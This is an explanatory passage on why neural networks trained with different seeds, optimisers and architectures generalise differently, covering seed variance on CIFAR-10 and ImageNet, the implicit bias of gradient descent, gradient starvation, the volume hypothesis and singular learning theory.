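A finite test set makes some networks look better than others by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, by training 60,000 networks with the same settings and different seeds. Some pairs differed by more than a percentage point on the 10,000 test images, which can make some seeds seem better than others.

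Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage had been luck. He compared the results with a simple model in which each image $i$ has its own probability $\varepsilon_i$ of being misclassified, and each network's errors are independent, like tosses of biased coins. For $n$ test images, the accuracy would then vary between runs with variance

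$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Any variance beyond this reflects real differences between the networks. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2}$, or roughly 0.03 points, for the real differences. Fully trained CIFAR-10 networks are therefore about equally accurate on the distribution they were trained for.

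Jordan applied the same method to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on standard ImageNet images and 0.071 on a second set collected to resemble them. On three sets that deliberately depart from ImageNet, it was between 0.18 and 0.26 points, and was highest for sketches. Jordan's method removes the variation caused by the choice of test images, so the differences on unfamiliar images are real, but they are small. Among 50 networks, he expects to find about one pair whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point, whereas the BERT copies differed by up to 72 points on a single type of sentence.

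Jordan also found no seeds that were good at unfamiliar images in general. A network's accuracy on sketches was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on ObjectNet. Only two of the shifted sets were noticeably correlated with each other, and both contain many sketch-like pictures. A developer who picks the run that scores best on one stress test therefore has little reason to expect it to do well on a different one.

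Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the resulting behaviour is just as arbitrary, because a tiny change to the starting weights can change the network's predictions about as much as a new seed does. Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied one randomly chosen starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

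### When the seed matters

The random seed can affect accuracy even on familiar inputs if training is too short or unstable. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.52 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained for only four passes through the data, and about 2 points for a large version of BERT fine-tuned on a small dataset. Held-out tests can reveal these differences, but not those that appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

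The two-weight network shows how such differences arise. Its only training example was the input (1, 2) with target 5, so every update moves the weights in the direction (1, 2). Starting from weights of (1, 1), training ends at (1.4, 1.8). Starting from (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8). Both networks output 5 on the training example, but on the input (2, −1) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 6. They gave the same outputs on that input before training, because no update affected them. Jordan cites an analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) that found a similar effect in a simple classifier. Without pre-training, the starting weights affected its behaviour more on kinds of input absent from training than on familiar inputs in new proportions.

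This may help to explain why seeds made little difference in a large study of tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns). In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 prediction tasks, such as predicting income in a new region or hospital readmission for patients admitted from a new source. When they retrained five types of model on three of the datasets with different seeds, accuracy barely changed, either on the training distribution or outside it, with four exceptions. Across all 15 tasks, accuracy on the training distribution had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy outside it.

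The same columns still describe people from another region, often with values that also occur in the training data, so the seed determines less of the model's behavior. Also, some of the models that Gardner and colleagues retrained were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. The seed still has some effect on models trained on tables. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) found "non-trivial" variation between runs on insurance data, even with the full training set. The variation was larger for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, than for simpler models. But the study measured loss on ordinary test data, so it does not contradict TableShift's result on shifted data.

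### What agreement between runs can hide

Gardner and colleagues selected their tasks because well-tuned models lose accuracy on the shifted data, by more than 34 percentage points in the worst case. Runs can therefore agree closely and still do badly. The clearest example is the passive sentences, on which all 100 copies of BERT scored between 0% and 4%. The consistency of their answers would have been a misleading measure of BERT's grasp of passives.

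The runs agree because they share almost everything except the seed, including the examples, the loss, the layout and often the pre-trained weights. They therefore also share an inductive bias. If that bias favours simple rules strongly enough, every agent trained in the corridor could learn "go right". Their agreement would then be evidence about the training procedure rather than about what the designers wanted.

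A small number of runs can also agree by chance. If one run in five reaches a different solution, as with the CLIP networks trained on squiggles, none of five runs will reach it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Disagreement between networks is more informative than agreement, because when two networks give different answers to a question with one correct answer, a developer knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct answer. To learn whether a shared answer is right, the developer needs inputs on which the intended rule and alternative rules give different results. McCoy and colleagues had such inputs only because they already suspected the word-overlap rule.

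## How gradient descent settles on one solution

Training runs that differ only in their seed share an inductive bias, part of which comes from gradient descent. In the simplest networks, we can calculate which of the equally good solutions gradient descent will reach, and therefore what the network will output on inputs unlike its training data.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training input $(x_1, x_2)$ has the form $(s, 3s)$ and the correct output is $s$. Each input has a small feature and a large one, and either is enough to determine the output. The network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which is $(w_1 + 3w_2)s$ on a training input, so its loss is zero whenever $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the small feature, $(0, 1/3)$ use only the large one, and infinitely many other solutions use both.

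The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the feature that the weight multiplies, so every update changes $w_2$ three times as much as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, they keep the form $(c, 3c)$ throughout training, and the loss reaches zero when $c + 9c = 1$. Gradient descent therefore ends at $(0.1, 0.3)$, where the large feature supplies 90% of the output.

On the input (1, −3), which never occurs in training, the two features disagree. The weights (0.1, 0.3) give an output of −0.8, while the equally good weights (1, 0) give an output of 1. Other starting weights lead to other answers:

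| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | −1.4 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

As in the earlier two-weight network, the differences come from a part of the starting weights that no update changes. Here it is $3w_1 - w_2$, because every update adds three times as much to $w_2$ as to $w_1$. In terms of the starting weights, the final output on (1, −3) is

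$$-0.8 + 0.6\,(3w_1 - w_2)$$

The same holds for any linear network, because each update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Training doesn't change any part of the starting weights that is at right angles to all of those inputs. If the weights start at zero, they have no such part, and gradient descent on the squared error reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) cite this as an established result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. In the example above, the sum of squares is 0.1 for (0.1, 0.3) and 1 for (1, 0).

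If the two starting weights are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the final output on (1, −3) varies between seeds by about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 1, the output varies by about 1.9. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes what remains of the starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies this remainder by 0.9999, which leaves 0.7% of it after 50,000 steps.

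The result also depends on the units of measurement. If the large feature is divided by three before training, the inputs become (s, s) and gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5). The unfamiliar input becomes (1, −1), and the output on it is 0 instead of −0.8, although the data contain the same information.

### The widest margin

Networks that sort inputs into two classes usually train on the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, where $y$ is the label (1 or −1) and $f(x)$ is the network's score. This loss keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side of zero, but it never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, so the weights have no final setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that the useful question is which direction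 they grow in.

Soudry and colleagues answered this for linear networks on separable data, which means that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. They proved that, from any starting point and with a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares that satisfies $y f(x) \ge 1$ for every training example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most as fast as $\ln \ln t$, so the direction of the weights tends to that of $\hat{w}$. This maximum-margin direction puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

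Each training example contributes exponentially less to the gradient as its score improves. Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary, and the weights grow in the direction of a combination of those examples.

The theorem's shortest-weight solution relies more on large features, because a feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight to widen the margin by the same amount. If s is 1 or −1 in the earlier example and the label is its sign, $\hat{w}$ is again (0.1, 0.3). The classifier then gives (1, −3) a negative score, matching the sign of the larger feature. More generally, when one of two features is always $k$ times the other, it contributes $k^2$ times as much to the score.

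The starting weights don't affect the final direction, but training may take extremely long to reach it. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, while the distance from the final direction typically falls only as $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps therefore means training for a million. If the weights in the example start at (10, 0), the loss is already below 0.0001 and the score on (1, −3) is positive. At a learning rate of 0.1, the score turns negative only after about six billion steps, so the starting weights would still determine the answer in any realistic run.

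Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why extra training can improve a network that already makes no training errors. According to the 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, the theorem also helps explain accuracy on new examples, because standard bounds guarantee a low error rate for classifiers with wide margins. Those bounds apply only to examples from the training distribution. On an input such as (1, −3), the wide margin only means that the classifier follows the large feature.

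### Strong patterns come first

A network with several layers also learns some patterns before others. This order can be calculated for a deep linear network, a model that Levine describes and that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved. The network multiplies its input by one matrix after another. It can compute only linear functions, but its weights change in a more complicated way during training than those of a single layer.

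A pattern here is a direction in the inputs that goes with a direction in the correct outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly they are correlated. Let $a$ be the amount of the pattern that the network has learned so far. For two layers,

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the speed of training. The factor $s - a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ is there because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weight in the other, so a pattern grows very slowly while both weights are near zero. Growth then speeds up and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$.

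If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at $a = 0.001$, a two-layer network learns half of the strong pattern by time 1.3τ and half of the weak one by 3.5τ. When it has learned 99% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 6% of the weak one. Its training loss therefore falls in steps, with long flat stretches between them. A single-layer network would learn the same fraction of both patterns at every moment, because its equation has no factor of $a$ on the right.

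The equation is exact only if the inputs are rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the patterns. The separation into clear steps also requires small starting weights. Levine reports that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a similar result in 2023 for two-layer nonlinear networks learning functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. In that result, the wait before each step depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. No comparable account exists for the nonlinear networks used in practice.

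With enough training, the deep linear network also learns the weak pattern, because each pattern has its own error term, which stays large until the network learns that pattern. The order in which the network learns the patterns therefore affects the final function only if training stops early. The logistic loss, by contrast, has no separate error term for each pattern.

### Gradient starvation

With the logistic loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{y f(x)})$. This factor is 0.5 when $y f(x)$ is 0 and 0.007 when it is 5. If one feature has already raised $y f(x)$ to 5, every other feature in that example receives about 1% of the gradient it would have received at the start. The network then learns little about the other features from that example, even if they predict the label equally well.

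*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation." It considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second, while examples of the opposite class contain neither. The second feature is enough to identify the class, but the trained network does not classify with high confidence an example that contains only that feature.

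A linear classifier that starts from zero weights shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of the examples in the class contain the rare feature. Its weight receives gradient only from those examples, which already have the highest scores, so it can never exceed a tenth of the common feature's weight. When the common feature's weight reaches 5, that feature alone gives the class a probability of 99%, while the rare feature alone gives at most 62%.

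In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed that feature strength can have the same effect. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups by a narrow gap, the network used only horizontal position. Its training loss was nearly zero and its predictions were confident, but the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and changes to the network's architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

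They also proved a version of this for a linear approximation of a neural network with two slightly overlapping features. Strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. Similarly, in the two-feature regression, one feature supplies 50% of the output when both are the same size and 10% when the other is three times as large.

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This stops a single feature from pushing the score ever higher, and in the crescent experiment the network learned a curved boundary again. They acknowledge that starvation can also be useful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent the network from fitting noise if the dominant feature remains reliable on new inputs.

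### Results for nonlinear networks

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that most exact results about the solutions training reaches concern linear networks or other simple cases. They propose measuring training's bias toward certain solutions instead. They treat the trained weights as the minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty, so the penalty's slope must cancel any slope that remains in the loss. The method recovered known penalties in simple cases, and they also used it to estimate the effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. A good fit does not prove that the estimated penalty would reproduce the network.

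The minimum-norm result applies most directly to very wide networks whose weights barely move from their starting values. These networks behave almost like linear models, and training selects the solution that is smallest by a measure derived from the network's architecture. But they do not learn new features, which limits what we can learn from them about networks that do.

Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, notes that Lyu and Li also saw the margin keep growing in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their theorem is weaker than the linear one because it shows only that training leads to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and a nonlinear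 network may have several such points. According to *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026), it is still largely an open question under what conditions training reaches the true maximum.

Liang and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero, trained using weight decay and SGD with added random noise. With few assumptions about the data or the starting weights, they proved that as the noise tends to zero, training reaches a function made of linear pieces joined along folds. The hidden units line up in at most $2P - 1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. Outside the outermost folds, the output continues in a straight line, whether or not the correct answers do. Together, the noise and the weight decay remove the influence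 of the starting weights, which plain gradient descent did not do in the two-feature example. But the proof requires infinite width and unlimited training time.

Random batches can also favour some solutions because training is unstable near others. Near a solution where the loss has curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the solution by $|1 - \eta h|$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, the distance grows, so a high learning rate rules out sharply curved solutions. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) found that solutions are more stable under SGD if the loss on different examples curves in the same directions. In a two-layer ReLU network, this favours learning features that many examples share over using a separate hidden unit for each example. The preference is stronger in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training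 method that seeks flat regions of the loss.

This analysis explains which solutions training can stay at, but not which of them it reaches. It also doesn't imply that training favors the intended rule over a shortcut that works on every training example, because such a shortcut is a shared feature too.

### The choice of optimiser

The solution also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, is called adaptive because it divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. On the inputs (s, 3s), the gradient for $w_2$ is always three times the gradient for $w_1$, so the division makes their steps equal (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in Adam's formula). Starting from zero, Adam ends at (0.25, 0.25) and outputs −0.5 on (1, −3), where gradient descent outputs −0.8. Soudry and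 colleagues stress that their theorem is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias.

The optimiser also affects how much the starting weights matter. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of different sizes. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% for every size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this range, so the poor results were not due to too little training.

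With Adam and two other modern optimisers, the range was between 4 and 5 points. SGD with a higher learning rate and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points, and a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that the effect of the starting size fades with the accumulated strength of weight decay and similar influences, not with the number of passes. For weight decay, the accumulated strength is its coefficient multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The same product determines how much the leftover part shrinks in the two-feature example.

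These tests used ordinary CIFAR-10 images and changed the size of the starting weights, so they don't show that the seed stops mattering on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan's networks still classified some images differently, although they were about equally accurate.

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models and measured their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They used three non-adaptive optimisers (plain SGD and two versions with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next) and two adaptive ones (Adam and RMSProp). The two groups performed about equally well on the training distribution. On shifted data, the best non-adaptive result beat the best adaptive one in 10 of 12 tasks. The table shows six of them.

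| Task | Best non-adaptive accuracy | Best adaptive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, across groups mentioned (CivilComments) | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Pictures in an unfamiliar style (DomainNet) | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| Objects on swapped backgrounds (Backgrounds Challenge) | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| Pictures in an unfamiliar style (PACS, ResNet-50) | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Digits at unfamiliar angles (Rotated MNIST) | 95.4% | 96.4% |
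| Digits with misleading colours (Colored MNIST, small network) | 40.6% | 89.3% |

Four of the ten wins were by less than one percentage point. Naganuma and colleagues also chose the best models in this comparison by their accuracy on the shifted data, which a developer could not normally do. In most tasks, the non-adaptive group also had three chances to produce the best result, while the adaptive group had two. A second comparison avoids both problems. Among models with similarly high accuracy on the training distribution, SGD with momentum outperformed Adam on shifted data in 11 of 12 tasks. The advantage therefore seems fairly consistent, though often small.

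Colored MNIST is the large exception. In training, a digit's colour predicts its label, but in the test the relationship is reversed. The non-adaptive optimisers learned the colour rule and scored below 50%. Naganuma and colleagues think the adaptive ones avoided this by memorising the training examples, including the dataset's deliberately wrong labels. The best score, 89.3%, is above the 85% they give as the limit for a model that has learned the true rule, so this network probably did not succeed by recognising shapes.

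### Which corridor rule a small network learns

Even for the corridor, nobody can yet predict in general whether a small nonlinear network will learn "go right" or "go to the coin". Levine listed this as an open problem in his September 2026 survey. In his setup, a two-layer network learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss to imitate an agent that always takes the best step, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find a formula for the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows the wrong rule when the two rules lead to different steps. The formula should be in terms of ε, the number of hidden units and how the corridor is encoded as input numbers.

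For linear policies, Levine reports that the answer is a theorem, and that the encoding determines the rule while the starting weights do not. The maximum-margin result shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is (1, k) when the coin is to the agent's right and (1, −k) when it is to the left, and a positive score means a step to the right. If the coin is always on the right in training, the weights grow in the direction (1, k). When the coin is on the left, this direction gives a score proportional to

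$$1 - k^2$$

If k is greater than 1, the score is negative and the agent goes left to the coin, but if k is less than 1, it goes right and misses the coin. With k = 3, the input for a coin on the left is (1, −3), the same input on which the two features disagreed. Someone who chose k = 0.5 instead, perhaps only to keep the inputs small, would get an agent that follows a different rule.

If even a few training episodes have the coin on the left, the maximum-margin weights become (0, 1/k), and the agent goes to the coin for every value of k. Any ε above zero gives the same limit, but the size of ε affects how long training takes to approach it, so a finite run with few such episodes can still produce an agent that goes right.

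Levine adds that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer as the linear case if training converges as those theories assume. Small nonlinear networks are harder to analyse because the starting weights can have a permanent effect. With ε = 0, for example, a hidden ReLU unit may output zero on the only training input, (1, k). It then receives no gradient and keeps its random starting weights, but it may still respond to (1, −k) and so influence the agent's step when the coin is on the left. If k = 1 and the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, each hidden unit has a one in four chance of behaving this way. The problem remains open for every finite width and every value of ε, even for a network with two hidden units that is never trained with the coin on the left.

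## Why simple functions are favoured

A network's inductive bias comes partly from gradient descent and partly from its architecture, the layout of its layers and connections. The architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. An untrained network with random weights is therefore more likely to compute the functions that have more settings.

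### Drawing weights at random

A single unit with two inputs, each either 1 or −1, is small enough to work out exactly. It adds up $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and outputs the sign of the result. There are four possible pairs of inputs, and so 16 ways to label them. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the 16 functions have these probabilities:

| Function | How many | Probability of each |
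|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same output, or copies or reverses one input | 6 | 10.8% |
| Labels one of the four pairs differently from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Reports whether the two inputs match or differ | 2 | 0% |

By one measure, a function is simpler when fewer inputs affect its output. The six functions that depend on at most one input make up 38% of the possible functions but 65% of the random draws. The last two have zero probability because a single unit cannot compute them, although a network with a hidden layer can.

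Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied this map from weights to functions in larger networks in 2019. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the functions' probabilities in that study varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as their descriptions grew longer. Mingard and colleagues found a similar decline in 2025, using computable stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate exactly. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, a function that needed 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely.

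The preference for simple functions is not inevitable. Mingard and colleagues also tried random networks in a "chaotic" regime, where small changes to an input can produce large changes in the output. These networks had a weaker preference for simple functions and did worse on new examples.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed that the architecture explains most of a trained network's success on new examples. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weight settings with low training loss, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume of weight space than those that generalise badly. Almost any method that reaches a low loss would then tend to find a network that generalises, and the particular bias of SGD would matter less.

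The most direct test is a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it gets every training example right and otherwise draws again. Two papers from 2024, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues, explain why this could work. Suppose each draw has a probability $p$ of computing exactly the right function. On average it takes $1/p$ draws to find it, so the procedure tries no more than about that many functions before it stops. As in the held-out guarantee, a function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that guess and check returns such a function is therefore at most

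$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon m}}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 1,700 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. But the number of examples needed grows with $\ln(1/p)$, so the guarantee is only useful if the architecture favours the right function. If $p$ were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the same guarantee would take about 230 million examples.

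Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD on small image tasks. When networks had similar loss, adjusted for the scale of their weights, the two methods gave similar accuracy on new images. They concluded that SGD's own bias was secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that this comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so training practically stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to the examples.

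To measure the effect, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. When the starting weights had a standard, smaller scale, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Changing the scale didn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

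Both sources of bias seem to matter in this experiment. A labelling chosen uniformly from all those that fit the 16 images would score about 50% on new ones. The architecture accounts for most of the improvement from 50% to 83%, and SGD adds about another 13 points. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved SGD's results but hardly affected those of guess and check, while adding layers made both worse.

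These experiments used at most 32 training examples, because guess and check quickly becomes impractical with more. A random labelling matches 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion tries. Random networks may need more or fewer tries, but the number still grows very fast as examples are added.

### Width and depth in a solvable case

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) examines the dispute using matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so this is possible only if the table has some structure. In a table of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second begins with 3, its other entry must be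 6.

The model produces its table by multiplying several weight matrices. The number of matrices is its depth, and the size of the inner ones is its width. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide model with random weights, the entries of the table behave like independent random numbers, so matching the measurements makes a model no more likely to have the rest of the table right. An earlier theorem shows that in a model with two linear layers, gradient descent can recover the table at any width if the starting weights are small and the measurements suitable, so success in this case provably depends on gradient descent.

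Depth can favour simple functions because the product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. If the hidden matrix the model is trying to recover also has rank one, a deep model that fits the measurements is probably close to that matrix everywhere. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth if the layers are linear and their product is rescaled to a fixed size.

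The second theorem depends on the architecture's bias toward rank one suiting the task, and a strong bias of this kind would be a disadvantage if the hidden table had a more complicated structure. The effect of depth also differs from Peleg and Hein's finding for image classifiers, so the matrix results don't establish what happens in ordinary networks. They do show that the volume hypothesis can hold for some network shapes but not others.

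### Larger training sets

Meanwhile, work on larger training sets had suggested the opposite. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular simulation to estimate the volume occupied by solutions with different test scores. In many of their models, most of the low-loss volume belonged to solutions that scored about as well on the test set as those found by SGD, or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting settings of the weights. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives $2^{75{,}958}$ settings. To estimate how many of these have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it adds a penalty to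 each combination it visits to make another visit less likely. When all combinations receive about equally many visits, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is.

Each cell in the table gives the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit every training image, followed by the average test accuracy of networks trained by SGD (using Adam for the updates), both in per cent. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits.

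| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

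SGD's advantage was between 17 and 27 points with 30 examples and between 7 and 12 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks on all the examples at once instead of in batches, which gives 12 comparisons in total. All 12 gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, eight narrowed further and four widened, three of them by about a point or less.

They conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The trend is clear when the accuracy gap is measured in percentage points, but such gaps tend to narrow as both methods approach 100%. The trend in the ratio of error rates is less consistent. On MNIST, the typical random solution for the base network made 1.6 times as many errors as SGD with 30 examples and 1.4 times as many with 600. For the wider network, the ratio rose from 1.6 to 1.8.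 Six hundred examples is also a very small training set, and ordinary networks don't restrict their weights to two values.

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume around a particular solution by moving away from it in random directions until its behaviour changes noticeably. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) used this method to put the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The volume hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of different solutions, so it can hold even though nobody could train a language model by random sampling. Scherlis and Belrose also deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on some held-out images. These classifiers had less volume around them than normal ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

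The solution with the most volume around it does not always generalize best. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images with one trained on only 600 of them. Both had low loss on the 600 images, but the network trained on the full set was much more accurate on new digits. It also had less volume around it, measured as the region of nearby weights where loss on the 600 images stays low. This difference in volume may explain why training on 600 images doesn't find the better solution.

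### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Watanabe, describes precisely how much of the space of possible weights good solutions take up. It starts from a loss $K$, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are, on average, from the true ones. Suppose the network has one weight $w$, between −1 and 1, and $K = w^2$. The values of $w$ with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is a fraction $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the range. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.000001, that fraction is 0.1%.

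A second weight would normally make good settings much rarer. With $K = a^2 + b^2$, they form a small disc around a single best point and make up only 0.00008% of the square of possible settings. With $K = a^2b^2$, however, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best settings form a cross, and the share of settings with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

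which is about 0.8%, or 10,000 times as much as for the disc. Large networks resemble the cross more than the disc, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

In general, the volume of settings with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller one means that good settings are more plentiful. It is 1/2 for $w^2$, 1 for $a^2 + b^2$ and 1/2 again for $a^2b^2$. The integer $m$, called the multiplicity, is 2 for the cross and 1 for the other two. For a model with $d$ weights and a single best point of the ordinary kind, $\lambda$ is $d/2$.

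Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which doesn't select one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior probability for every setting, multiplies this by the probability that the setting gave to the training data, and averages the predictions of all settings using the results as weights. If the model can represent the truth exactly and meets some technical conditions, the expected error after $n$ examples, measured in the same way as $K$, is approximately $\lambda/n$ for large $n$. The negative logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole gave to the data is

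$$nS_n + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

plus a remainder that stays bounded. $S_n$ is the average loss that the true probabilities themselves would have on the sample.

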